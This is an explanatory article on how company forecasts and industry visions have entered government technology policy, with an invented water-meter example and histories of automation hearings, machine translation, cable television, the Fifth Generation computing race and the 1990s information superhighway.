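# How industry futurism and vendor forecasts have shaped government technology policy

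## How a company's forecast becomes part of government policy

Governments have to plan for technologies that few people use yet, and much of what officials read about the future of these technologies comes from the companies that sell them. A vendor forecast is a statement about a technology's future that a company selling it makes, pays for or repeats. Since the 1950s, officials have encountered these forecasts when planning for factory automation, cable television, the internet, electronic health records, mobile networks and artificial intelligence (AI), and have incorporated some into national strategies, budgets and laws.

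A company gains if the government believes its forecast, because orders, subsidies or favorable rules may follow. Its investors gain too, as do consultancies that sell advice on adopting the technology and think tanks that depend on the industry for funding. An interested forecast is one whose author or funder gains if people believe it. Such a forecast can still be honest and correct, but readers need a reason to trust it other than the firm's confidence. The obvious source is independent assessment, meaning analysis by a body that neither sells the technology nor depends on its sellers for money.

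Companies also describe whole future societies, often without giving numbers. Industry futurism includes visions like the "wired nation" that cable television would create, or Industrie 4.0, the German picture of factories full of connected machines. A vision can imply a policy, such as laying cable or funding factories, without making any claim precise enough to be proved wrong.

### Forecast, scenario, potential estimate and target

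An invented company, Calder Meters, sells a water meter that warns a household when a pipe leaks. Almost none of the country's ten million homes have one.

Calder's managers write, "By 2035, six million homes will have a leak-detecting meter." Anyone can check this forecast by counting the meters in 2035.

They might instead write: "If water prices double, eight million homes will have one by 2035; if prices hold steady, two million." This is a scenario, a possible future that its author describes without claiming it is the most likely. Scenarios are part of what planners call foresight, which *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations*, by the Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente, describes as the articulation of possible futures. If prices rise by a third instead, the count in 2035 will not prove either half of Calder's sentence wrong.

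An example of a potential estimate is "Leak-detecting meters could save the country $500 million a year." Calder's economists reached the figure by multiplying ten million homes by $50 of water saved in each, so it holds only if every home has a meter and every household fixes every leak the meter reports. If six million homes have meters, as Calder itself forecasts, and half of those households fix their leaks, the saving falls to $150 million, before subtracting the price of the meters.

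The government's statement that "Eight million homes will have a leak-detecting meter by 2035" is a target, meaning that it describes what the government intends to bring about. Ministers can meet or miss the target, but they cannot be wrong about it in the way Calder can be wrong about its forecast.

A minister who says in a speech that meters "will save $500 million a year" has turned an estimate of potential savings into a forecast by changing one verb, and has dropped the condition about every home. This can mislead people even if nobody lied. A less obvious problem arises if the ministry adopts Calder's forecast of six million homes as its target and subsidises meters until it gets there. The forecast then comes true because the government acted on it, and the count in 2035 no longer shows whether Calder judged the market well.

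### The routes into a government document

In the simplest case, officials copy a company's figure into a strategy paper, as they did in the 1990s with the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Once one ministry has published a number, others can cite the ministry, and their footnotes no longer name the company.

A commissioned study is research that an interested party pays a consultancy, think tank or university to do. Calder might hire respected economists to work out what full adoption would save. The economists could do every sum correctly, but they would have answered only the question Calder chose, not whether mending the water mains would save more at a lower cost.

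Companies also sit on advisory bodies. If Calder's chief engineer joins the water ministry's committee on leakage, the forecast may enter the committee's report as common knowledge, without a citation. This route is the hardest to reconstruct years later. A political leader who repeats an executive's remark leaves a clearer public record, but the remark may have no method behind it to inspect. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, adopted company chiefs' timelines when she said that AI would approach human reasoning the following year.

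Testimony to legislators and responses to consultations are better documented. In the United States, an agency that proposes a rule must generally publish it, invite written comments and consider them before issuing the final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal dockets about AI. A docket is the public file on a proposed rule or a request for information. The study tested for information capture, in which firms gain control over a decision through the volume and technical difficulty of what they submit.

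In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Most of the sources businesses cited were websites. Businesses did not cite their own work unusually often; 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for 55% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

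This does not prove that companies have little sway, because Tran and colleagues measured only what firms put in writing. They note that firms have an enormous advantage over other groups in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. A forecast asserted without evidence may also be harder for an official to assess than one backed by many papers, because it gives the official nothing to check.

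The research that Tran and colleagues review is mixed on whether comments change rules. Yackee and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Love, who analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, and argued that agencies cite comments partly to build a record they can defend in court. So a company's forecast can appear in a government document without having changed the rule.

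### Promises that become requirements

The sociology of expectations, a branch of the social study of science, examines how forecasts affect events before anyone can know whether they are true. Its starting point is *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993), a doctoral study whose central claim is that "promises are converted into requirements". The study covers three cases. At the chemical company AKZO, expectations set the agenda of a research project and protected the project. In the second case, a social world formed around membrane technology because of what the technology might one day do. The third case was the worldwide race to build high-definition television.

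Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe this process as a cycle. Someone makes a promise, which at first is a vague picture of a possible world. Others work out from it which specific functions the technology must have. Those functions justify a protected space, with funding and a research project, in which engineers try to deliver them. The results lead to a revised promise and another round. The gap between promise and technology may narrow over many rounds. The paper also describes a less orderly course, in which expectations grow, collapse more or less suddenly, and may later grow again.

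Suppose the water ministry accepts Calder's promise that meters will end household water waste. It funds a programme, and the programme's engineers specify the smallest leak a meter must detect. Colleges train installers. The ministry then asks each local council for its meter plan, and a council without one has to explain why. By then, a council that asks whether the meters save water looks late in adopting them, even though nobody has established that they do.

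Brown and Michael argue in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003) that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when investors must keep paying for something unproven. Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente argue more generally, in their 2006 editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, that expectations help bring a technology about by attracting money and allies. In some areas of clean technology, Borup and Konrad observe, policymakers rather than companies start the process by producing the vision and trying to enlist the engineers.

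*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises Bareis and Katzenbach's study of national AI strategies in China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and as a reason for the state to lead. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such visions lock governments in, because investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept.

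Most of this evidence comes from case studies and close readings of texts. These show convincingly how a promise can organise people's work, but they reveal much less about what officials would have done without it. Technologies that succeeded went through the cycle too, so the fact that a promise became a requirement does not show whether it was a bad one.

### Why a ready-made future gets attention

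Before a company's forecast can become policy, somebody in government has to notice it. The policy agenda is the set of problems and options that a government treats as needing a decision. Signé (2026) points out in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* that limited attention and resources keep most problems off the agenda.

The best-known account of which proposals governments take up is by the political scientist John Kingdon, who based it on American health and transport policy and published it in 1984. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it as an explanation of policymaking under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon separated three streams of activity. In the problem stream, officials notice conditions such as a drought or bad figures. In the policy stream, specialists and interest groups develop solutions, often long before anybody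 wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and the public mood. Now and then the streams meet and open a policy window, a short period in which an advocate can join a solution to a problem, though most windows close before anyone uses them.

A short deadline favours whoever already has a solution. When a drought comes, the water minister needs an answer within weeks. Calder already has a product, a price, a figure of $500 million and a picture of the country in 2035 that is short enough for a speech. A university team may need a year to compare meters with repairing the mains, and will probably start only once the drought has made the question urgent. Its independent assessment could therefore arrive too late even if nobody tries to suppress it.

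The technology that gets the most attention may not be the one that matters most. In the 1980s, industrial robots dominated public and policy discussion, but programmable logic controllers, the computers that run factory machinery, arguably had more effect and drew far less notice.

Kingdon's account deals mainly with how issues gain attention. It is weaker on the later stages, when treasuries estimate a proposal's cost and legislators amend it or let it die. A vendor forecast that put an issue on the agenda may therefore have had little effect on the eventual law.

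### When influence amounts to capture

Critics often call the result regulatory capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define this as regulation being repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry ...". Because the definition requires intent and action, they hold that showing an industry benefited from a rule is not enough to prove capture. The benefit could come from coincidence, from officials' mistakes, or from a rule that serves the public and happens to suit the firms.

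They ask for three things from anyone who alleges it:

- an account of the public interest that others could argue against and show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the regulator would come to share the railroads' views. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of regulatory capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

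Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, applies the same caution to statistical evidence. Several generations of researchers have found that agencies' decisions correlate with what the industry wanted, but few could rule out other explanations, such as public and private interests coinciding. The regulation scholar Martin Lodge called this standard of proof a high bar in his review, *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* (2014). Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss real cases, but they think false alarms are more common. In an essay on ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the purposes written into statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld as a practical measure of the public interest.

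Suppose the country gets its meters and they save almost nothing. Calder lobbied for them and profited, but if its managers believed their own forecast, they did not knowingly push policy away from the public interest, so this is not capture by Carpenter's standard. The country has still wasted its money. It can therefore be possible to show that a forecast misled a government without proving capture.

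Shutting companies out would not solve the problem either. Calder knows what its meters cost to build, how often they fail and how many its factory can make in a year, and no ministry holds those records. AI regulators also depend on the firms they oversee, which are often best placed to produce the technical expertise. In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, cited by Tran and colleagues, the officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Calder has no special knowledge of whether a household will call a plumber when the alarm sounds, and the $500 million depends on that. Universities are not automatically neutral either. In the ProMarket essay, Carpenter warned that they have interests of their own and rely increasingly on corporate and government money.

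### Five questions for each case

A reader who meets a company's figure in a government document can ask:

1. Who made the forecast, and who paid for it?
2. How did it reach the document?
3. What did officials use it for?
4. What independent assessment existed at the time?
5. What happened afterwards?

The third is easy to skip. If officials only quoted Calder's $500 million in a foreword, deleting it would change nothing. But if the treasury cut the water budget by $500 million a year because it expected that saving, an error in the forecast affects people's water supply. The fourth includes the words "at the time" because an assessment published three years after the decision could not have informed it, while one that sat unread in the ministry's own library could have.

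The fifth question sounds like the simplest, but answering it requires a record that governments do not always keep. Someone has to write down the forecast with its date and conditions, and later count the same thing the forecaster counted. Calder promised meters in homes. If a ministry later reports the number of meters shipped, it is measuring something else, and the result makes both the ministry and Calder look better.

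## Automation, cable television and the Fifth Generation, 1955 to 1992

### Automation and jobs

The US Congress held its first hearings on automation in October 1955. Over nine days a subcommittee asked how the new machinery would affect jobs and investment. Its report, *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955), lists 27 witnesses: 14 from companies, six from unions, three from government, two professors, a former chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, and Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution. Some of the company witnesses came from firms that made the machine tools and controls under discussion, and others came from firms that bought them, such as Ford.

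According to the encyclopedia entry *Diebold, John Theurer*, John Diebold popularised the word "automation" in a 1952 book about the coming of the automatic factory, and founded a consulting firm in 1954 after his employer fired him for advocating computers. His income then depended on companies preparing for the change he predicted.

Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of unions, had an interest too, since his members held the jobs at risk. Time magazine's *Automation* reported his example of an engine-block line on which 41 workers did what had once taken 117. Reuther expected whole plants and offices to run under electronic control, and warned of "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression" if the government did not plan. The next day Benjamin Fairless, chairman of US Steel, told a chamber of commerce meeting that such fears were "just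 plain silly". He said that the number of telephone operators had grown by 79% between 1940 and 1950, as dial telephones spread, and that manufacturing jobs had grown by 73% in 15 years.

Both men could be right about the past. Reuther's line needed 65% fewer workers to make the same engines, but nobody could work out from that how many more engines people would buy. Fairless counted from 1940, when American factories had not fully recovered from the Depression, so part of his 73% would have appeared under any technology. Neither man had a method for forecasting the next ten years from these figures.

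They also lacked a common definition. *Automation and Urban Planning* (American Society of Planning Officials, 1960) reviewed the competing ones. Ford's witness meant the automatic handling of parts between production processes, which allowed carmakers to call automation a normal step in a long history. Diebold meant a new way of analysing and organising work as a system, and Reuther called even the philosophy of automation revolutionary. Engineers saw the novelty as feedback, in which a machine measures its own output, compares it with the instruction and corrects the difference. A traffic light on a timer has no feedback, because it changes on schedule however long the queue is. The subcommittee adopted the broadest meaning available, which covered all new automatic and electronic processes and even "improved know-how generally", and was too broad for anyone to check a forecast of automation's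 effects.

Industry was publishing its own view of the future at the same time. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Calling all jobs* (1955) introduced readers to "the automatic machine age", and an official of the association testified at the hearings. General Electric's magazine, *The Monogram* (1955), put the testimony of the company's president, Ralph Cordiner, on its November cover. The official findings included at least one seller's forecast. To support their view that the country stood on the threshold of a new industrial age, the members quoted David Sarnoff, head of the electronics company RCA, who called the simultaneous arrival of electronics and atomic power "a portent of amazing changes ahead".

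In *Labor's End*, Resnikoff (2022) treats automation as an ideology. He argues that the word expressed a conviction that progress must abolish manual labour, and that industry used it to hide how hard people still worked. The 1955 testimony supports the first claim, since no witness opposed automation and union leaders shared the conviction. It cannot settle the second, which depends on what employers intended.

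The subcommittee proposed no broad legislation, despite the talk of a new age. It recommended keeping the economy prosperous so that displaced workers could find other jobs, and asked for more technical education and better statistics on productivity and occupations. A threatened shortage of scientists, technicians and skilled workers disturbed its members most, and the witnesses were nearly unanimous about it. As a warning, they cited evidence that the Soviet Union was graduating engineers at nearly twice the American rate.

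The forecasts about working hours at the hearings were specific enough to test. Union witnesses expected a much shorter working week, while most industrial witnesses expected little near-term change because people would prefer buying more goods to working less. The industrial witnesses were closer. According to government figures, average annual hours in private nonfarm work fell about 3%, from 2,043 in 1955 to 1,979 in 1964.

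### The 1966 Commission

Unemployment kept attention on automation. It was about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953, and afterwards each economic recovery left it higher than the last. The U.S. Senate's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) records a subcommittee hearing that July with the secretaries of commerce and labor on bills to create a national commission. President Lyndon Johnson signed the law on 19 August. It gave the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress a year to work and required it to look ten years ahead.

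Reuther was one of its fourteen members, along with two other union presidents, Joseph Beirne of the Communications Workers and Albert Hayes of the Machinists. Members from industry included Edwin Land of Polaroid, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments and Philip Sporn, former head of the utility American Electric Power. The civil rights leader Whitney Young and the sociologist Daniel Bell also served. The New York Review of Books pointed out that only two members were economists, Robert Solow and the chairman, Howard Bowen.

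John Snyder, who had testified in 1955 as president of U.S. Industries, a maker of automatic machinery, died in April 1965 while a member of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Thomas Watson Jr., chairman of IBM, took his seat in July. The Commission's 1966 report, *Technology and the American Economy*, records that Watson joined the discussions but "dissociated himself from any recommendations involving computers because IBM manufactures and sells them". This mattered because the Commission went on to propose a national computerised system for matching people with jobs. The acknowledgements record no similar step by Haggerty, whose company made transistors.

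The Commission ordered its own studies and published them without endorsing them. Frank Lynn traced 20 major innovations and found that the average time from basic discovery to commercial product had fallen from 37 years before 1920 to 14 years after 1944. Edwin Mansfield, using 12 innovations in four industries, found only a slight and unclear tendency for new methods to spread faster than before. The members concluded from these small samples that if a major discovery takes up to 14 years to reach the market and perhaps five more to have a large effect, whatever will matter economically within ten years is probably already in commercial development, where people can find and study it. The footnotes include a 1965 study that Diebold's firm prepared for Beirne's union.

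The Commission attributed persistently high unemployment to slow growth in production. If output per hour rises by 2.8% a year, the same production needs fewer workers, and if the labour force also grows by 1.9%, more people want work. A fall of 0.3% to 0.4% in average hours offsets a little of this. Production therefore has to grow by about 4.3% a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960, when the labour force was growing more slowly, production rose by 2.4% a year, and the Commission calculated that another 0.4 percentage points of annual growth would have held unemployment steady. After 1960 production grew by more than 4.5% a year, helped by tax cuts and other government measures, and unemployment fell from 5.6% to 4.1% by the end of 1965.

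The Commission blamed "passive public policy" for the high unemployment and denied that faster technological progress had caused it, but found that technology affected which people lost their jobs. Between 1947 and 1964 the number of farm owners and farm workers fell from 8.2 million to 4.8 million, and the members wrote that many of them exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

All fourteen members signed the report, although some added conflicting comments. Young, Anna Rosenberg Hoffman and the three union presidents wanted more urgency and said that trend productivity growth had increased by over 50% since before the war. That is correct for the whole private economy, where growth rose from 2% a year to 3.2%. Without farming it rose from 2% to 2.5%, an increase of a quarter, so farming accounted for much of the acceleration that seemed to come from industry. Sporn and Haggerty complained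 that the report gave technology too little credit.

The Commission saw no sharp break in technical progress and expected none in the coming decade. It also expected output per hour to rise no more than about 2.8% a year, and from the early 1970s productivity growth slowed. Unemployment was already falling as the Commission wrote, which supported its view. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2014) puts the rate at 5.0% when Johnson signed the law and 3.8% when the report came out; the Commission's own figures are 5.1% and 4.0%. The fall made it easier to believe the Commission's finding and to ignore its recommendations, which included a guaranteed minimum income for families and public jobs for people whom nobody else would hire. Under President Nixon, Congress debated a version of the income guarantee but did not pass it.

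### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In November 1966 another expert panel in Washington reported on a narrower subject, machine translation. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University had shown a computer translating more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, the linguist in charge at Georgetown, predicted that electronic translation might be achieved in important fields within five years, perhaps three, and IBM put his prediction in its press release. American agencies, which wanted to read Soviet science, spent about $20 million on the research over the following decade.

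The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation then asked for an outside opinion. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. Its members included linguists, a psychologist and computer scientists. David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, both members, had worked on machine translation.

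Pierce's committee first looked for the shortage of translators that machines were supposed to relieve, and found none. It also compared prices and had readers rate how intelligible human and machine translations were. It found machine translation slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation. The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and recommended paying for basic research on language and for tools to help human translators. The agencies followed this advice, and federal funding for machine translation nearly stopped for more than a decade.

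ALPAC assessed existing machine translation better than it predicted the technology's future. By 1977 a Canadian system was translating weather bulletins every day, and the European Commission had begun using a commercial program, Systran. Critics have also objected that ALPAC mainly considered American agencies' need for Russian-to-English translation, although other countries needed to translate other languages. The committee's pessimistic forecast was no more certain than an optimistic one, but it was part of the reason that researchers who might have made progress in the 1970s went without funds.

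Still, it is a rare case of a government paying to test a promise and then changing its spending. The funders had a strong reason to want the truth because they were also the users, and their own staff would be left with unreadable papers if the machines did not work.

### The wired nation

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American television, did not buy cable service, so it would lose nothing if a forecast about cable failed. Cable began around 1950 as community antenna television (CATV), which brought television to places with poor reception. Local broadcasters feared the competition and persuaded the FCC to restrict cable. By the mid-1960s, FCC rules kept cable operators out of the 100 largest television markets.

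Within a few years a very different idea of cable had spread, in which it would carry banking, shopping, library data, school lessons and mail, and let viewers respond. The journalist Ralph Lee Smith named this future "The Wired Nation" in a 1970 magazine article and a 1972 book. *The cable fable revisited* (1987), by the media scholar Thomas Streeter, traced how the idea influenced policy. He expanded it as *Blue Skies and Strange Bedfellows* (1997).

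Most of the optimistic forecasts about cable television came from outside the cable companies. Irving Kahn, president of the largest cable company, told Congress in 1969 about cable's great potential, but as proof he cited a "great and growing body of competent, impartial opinion". He later went to prison for bribing city officials during a franchise negotiation. Also in 1969, the Electronic Industries Association, whose members made equipment, filed a paper with the FCC forecasting a profound change in how society was structured. People in the trade called such predictions the "blue sky scenario", often with some sarcasm.

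The opinion Kahn borrowed came from people with other aims. The economists Harold Barnett and Edward Greenberg proposed "wired city television" in 1968 because they thought too few channels reached each home. A presidential task force under Eugene Rostow adopted a similar argument that year and suggested cable might ease the alienation behind urban unrest. The Rand Corporation published more than a dozen reports in three years, with money from the Ford Foundation and others. Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobby, wanted a new communications law to open the network to everyone. Smith himself warned against local monopolies and concentrated ownership.

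Streeter argues that these differences went unnoticed because everyone used the same language about a new technology. Congress never seriously considered the lobby's proposed law, but the lobby's support for cable mattered. New York City published a mostly practical report on cable franchises, but the FCC and the press picked up its closing passage on cable's "glittering" promise. The technology's name also changed. In 1969 a standard index of American magazines listed six articles with "CATV" in their titles and two with "cable". In 1971 it listed five with "CATV" and ten with "cable".

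Evidence against the technical argument was available at the time. Nearly two-thirds of the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels that the FCC had set aside were empty, which suggested that a shortage of channels was not the obstacle to better television. The legal scholar Richard Posner concluded in 1972 that the market was thin. His article appeared in a journal published by AT&T, which had its own reasons to be unenthusiastic about cable, but anyone could check that the channels were empty. Congress did not create its Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that might have examined such claims, until October 1972.

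In February 1972 the FCC let cable operators into the large markets, on conditions that came close to a specification for the wired nation. New systems there had to have room for at least 20 channels and to match each broadcast channel with equal capacity for other uses. They had to set aside channels for the public, for schools and for local government. They also had to be capable of carrying signals, though not speech, from the subscriber back to the operator. The FCC left it to the market whether this return capacity was used, so an operator could comply without ever carrying a message from a viewer.

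Streeter thinks that shared talk about technology, along with steady lobbying by operators and their financiers, made this reversal possible. His evidence shows how the talk spread, but it is harder to show that the FCC would have refused without it. The most commercially important clause, on which distant stations a cable system could import, came from a bargain that cable operators, broadcasters and copyright owners struck in November 1971 with White House help. The vision seems to have influenced the conditions the FCC set more than its decision to give permission.

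The FCC revised and relaxed the rules through the 1970s, and in 1979 the Supreme Court struck down the channel capacity and public access requirements. The most serious attempt at two-way television was QUBE, which Warner opened in Columbus, Ohio, in 1977 and abandoned with its partner American Express in 1984. Cities had won promises of interactive service when they awarded franchises, but operators dropped all of these promises in later negotiations. A 1984 law stopped cities from regulating subscription fees.

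Streeter concluded in 1987 that the talk about cable had "helped shape an institution that it failed to describe". Cable did grow enormously. About 60% of the television audience subscribed by the time he revised his account, and subscribers had many more channels, but these mostly showed films and programmes that had already appeared elsewhere. Six companies served almost half of all subscribers. Public access channels survived on little money, though Kirkpatrick, in *Bringing Blue Skies Down to Earth*, considers it astounding that ordinary citizens got any such control over American media. Two-way traffic came to cable lines when operators began selling internet access in the late 1990s, about 25 years after the rules that had required room for it.

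### The Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign researchers to Tokyo to hear its plan for a "fifth generation" of computers. A committee under Tohru Moto-oka, an engineer at the University of Tokyo, had prepared the plan with help from government laboratories and computer makers. Earlier generations had differed in their components, from valves to densely packed chips. The new machines were meant to reason from stored facts at up to a billion logical steps a second. The planned uses included a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90% accuracy, although the ALPAC report had criticised machine translation in the United States 15 years earlier.

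These were targets, and John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, explained their motive in a draft *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). Many people, including many in Japan, thought the country relied too heavily on imported science, and the project was one attempt to break the habit of copying. MITI had hoped the manufacturers would match its funding. Eight of them lent engineers but declined to pay, which suggests that the firms best placed to judge the project did not expect to earn much from it soon.

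People abroad read the targets as a forecast of what Japan would achieve. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck did most to spread this reading in their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*. They predicted that knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s, and warned that America was in deep trouble unless it organised a systematic effort to compete. Knowledge engineering means building expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Feigenbaum had led one of the main groups that invented these systems and had co-founded two companies that sold them, Teknowledge and the firm later called IntelliCorp. In *Machinery of the Mind*, Johnson (1984) reports that both companies showed their products at the field's annual convention the year after *The Fifth Generation* appeared.

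Feigenbaum also had extensive contacts in the Japanese project and was better informed about it than nearly any other American. That made him a good source on what the Japanese were attempting, but gave him no special insight into whether they would succeed. Officials using the book should also have considered that his market forecast covered his own companies' sales, and that he stood to gain if it alarmed readers.

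Governments committed money quickly:

| Programme | Planned money | Who shaped the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982 to 1992 | About ¥54 billion spent, from the government | MITI, with academics, state laboratories and manufacturers |
| Strategic Computing, US, 1983 to 1993 | About $1 billion over ten years | Officials at DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency |
| Alvey, Britain, 1983 to 1988 | £350 million, of which £200 million public | A committee under John Alvey of British Telecom |
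| ESPRIT, European Community, first phase 1984 to 1988 | 1.5 billion ECU, half of it public | The European Commission and twelve large electronics firms |

Firms were most directly involved in shaping ESPRIT. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, invited the heads of twelve companies, including Siemens, Philips, Olivetti, Thomson and Britain's ICL, to work out what the research should cover, and those companies then took part in the programme. In Britain, officials and industrialists who had been to the Tokyo conference came home alarmed, and the government appointed Alvey's committee within months. It recommended a national programme in which companies and universities would work together and each project would share its results. Both groups had more of a financial interest in the outcome than ALPAC had.

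DARPA's officials were planning Strategic Computing before Feigenbaum and McCorduck published, so the book cannot have given them the idea, but it helped them sell the programme. They could tell Congress that Japan threatened American leadership in computing, although the plan was to build a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage a battle. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp both worked on the programme. Roland (2002) discusses them in *Strategic Computing*, a history of the initiative, as part of the search for a generic expert system, a single program that could serve many fields.

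The risk that received the least attention in the comparison with Japan was that artificial intelligence systems would fail in use. DARPA published its plan in the autumn of 1983. The next year, members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a new group of American computer scientists, argued that no amount of testing could make artificial intelligence reliable in the confusion of a real battle.

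The driverless vehicle followed a road at about 3 kilometres an hour in its first public demonstration in 1985 and reached about 20 two years later. Because each demonstration had to work on the day, engineers were pushed to prepare for the next one instead of doing harder research. Roland titles this part of his account "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". DARPA dropped the vehicle before the end of the decade and merged the rest of the programme into a wider federal effort on high-performance computing. Strategic Computing paid for work on parallel computers, chips and speech recognition that others later used, but it did not produce the general expert system.

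The Japanese engineers built much of what they had designed. Their largest machines, with hundreds of processors, passed 100 million logical steps a second, the low end of the planned range. But the project had abandoned most of its aims for translation and speech. Ordinary workstations had also improved so fast that few customers had a reason to buy a special machine for logic. In June 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone. By then the American market for expert systems had shrunk and Teknowledge had merged with another company.

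Feigenbaum and McCorduck were therefore wrong about the 1990s. But fear of Japan had brought their field a great deal of money, much of it spent on useful research. A government could reasonably have funded that research without believing the forecast, though it would have had to justify the budget by the quality of the work, which is harder to do in a speech than pointing to a rival.

Britain kept the best record of its programme's results. Ministers commissioned an evaluation of Alvey from research groups at the universities of Sussex and Manchester while the programme was still running, and the evaluators reported in 1991. They found that companies and universities had learned to work together and had met many of their technical goals, but that British firms were no more competitive. In 1990 Fujitsu had bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker and a participant in both Alvey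 and ESPRIT. Fujitsu was one of the eight companies that had lent engineers to the Fifth Generation, but it had built its strength on conventional mainframes.

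## The information superhighway and the internet traffic claim, 1991 to 2001

### The computer makers and the Agenda for Action

American computer makers were asking for a national information network before the Clinton administration took office. Their chief executives lobbied through the Computer Systems Policy Project (CSPP), whose thirteen members in 1993 included IBM, Apple, Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems. In December 1991 President George H. W. Bush signed a law to fund supercomputers and a faster research network. That month CSPP argued that the programme should also serve hospitals, schools and factories. Senator Al Gore, who had sponsored the law, had been promoting fast national networks since the 1980s.

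CSPP published a fuller paper in January 1993, days before Gore became vice president. The executives asked the new administration to make a national information infrastructure a public goal, set up a high-level council for it and pay for early research. Companies would build and run the network, which CSPP estimated could create as much as $300 billion a year in new sales across a range of industries. Computer makers would sell equipment no matter who laid the cables, and telephone and cable companies would bear most of the cost if customers did not come.

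The White House issued its strategy, *The National Information Infrastructure: Agenda for Action*, in September 1993. Its first principle was to promote private investment. As CSPP had proposed, the administration left construction to companies and took on research funding, trial projects and rules. The strategy also quoted the $300 billion figure and credited it to CSPP. The administration then set up an advisory council of people from outside government. One of its two chairmen was Edward McCracken, head of Silicon Graphics, a CSPP member company.

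The $300 billion sales forecast equaled more than 4% of US GDP in 1993. It had no date, so nobody could later check it against actual sales. It also left out the sales that existing businesses would lose, such as a video shop's rentals when families ordered films over the network instead. The strategy's estimate of health care savings was wide, from $36 billion to $100 billion a year.

The quotation proves that officials used CSPP's paper, but not that CSPP changed the policy, because Gore had wanted much the same thing for years. The two sides disagreed on encryption. Computer makers wanted to sell strong encryption freely, while the administration promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let law enforcement agencies obtain the keys to scrambled calls.

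Critics who thought the plan favoured industry said so at the time. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which had questioned Strategic Computing in the 1980s, warned in 1993 that a few companies might control both the wires and what travelled over them, and that they would build a network for selling entertainment. In 1994 a National Research Council committee under Leonard Kleinrock, a pioneer of computer networks, recommended an open network to which any company or user could connect, much as on the internet. The superhighway therefore received independent assessment within a year of the strategy.

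The companies that were to build the superhighway mostly had interactive television in mind. Time Warner, whose predecessor had tried QUBE in Columbus, opened a new version in Orlando, Florida, in 1994 and closed it in 1997. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) describes the excitement over "500 channels to the home" and the large financial losses that followed. According to the paper, most people in 1993 and 1994 still expected the superhighway to be a mixture of connected networks, and came to think the internet would carry everything only later in the decade.

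### The Bangemann group

In Europe, executives wrote the strategy themselves. In December 1993 the European Union's heads of government asked a group of prominent people for a report, and Martin Bangemann, the commissioner for industry, chaired the group. Its members included the heads of the Spanish telephone company Telefónica and of Siemens, Philips, Olivetti and ICL, four companies that had helped plan the ESPRIT research programme ten years earlier. Étienne Davignon, who had brought those four together as a commissioner, was also a member, now as a businessman. Pascual Maragall, the mayor of Barcelona, was one of the few members from outside business, and no trade union or consumer organisation had a seat.

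The group reported in May 1994 and urged the Union to "put its faith in market mechanisms", end the national telephone monopolies quickly and avoid new subsidies. It warned that the first countries to enter the information society would gain the most, an argument that resembled the alarm over Japan's Fifth Generation. It also proposed ten applications, including distance learning, road traffic management and health care networks, and set a target of ten million teleworking jobs by 2000.

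The Commission turned the report into an action plan within two months. The plan kept the emphasis on private investment and the proposed applications, and added a heading for social and cultural questions, which the executives had treated briefly. National governments had already agreed in 1993 to open telephone services to competition by 1998. In November 1994 they agreed to open the underlying networks by the same date, as the Bangemann group had wanted. The group probably sped up a change that was already under way.

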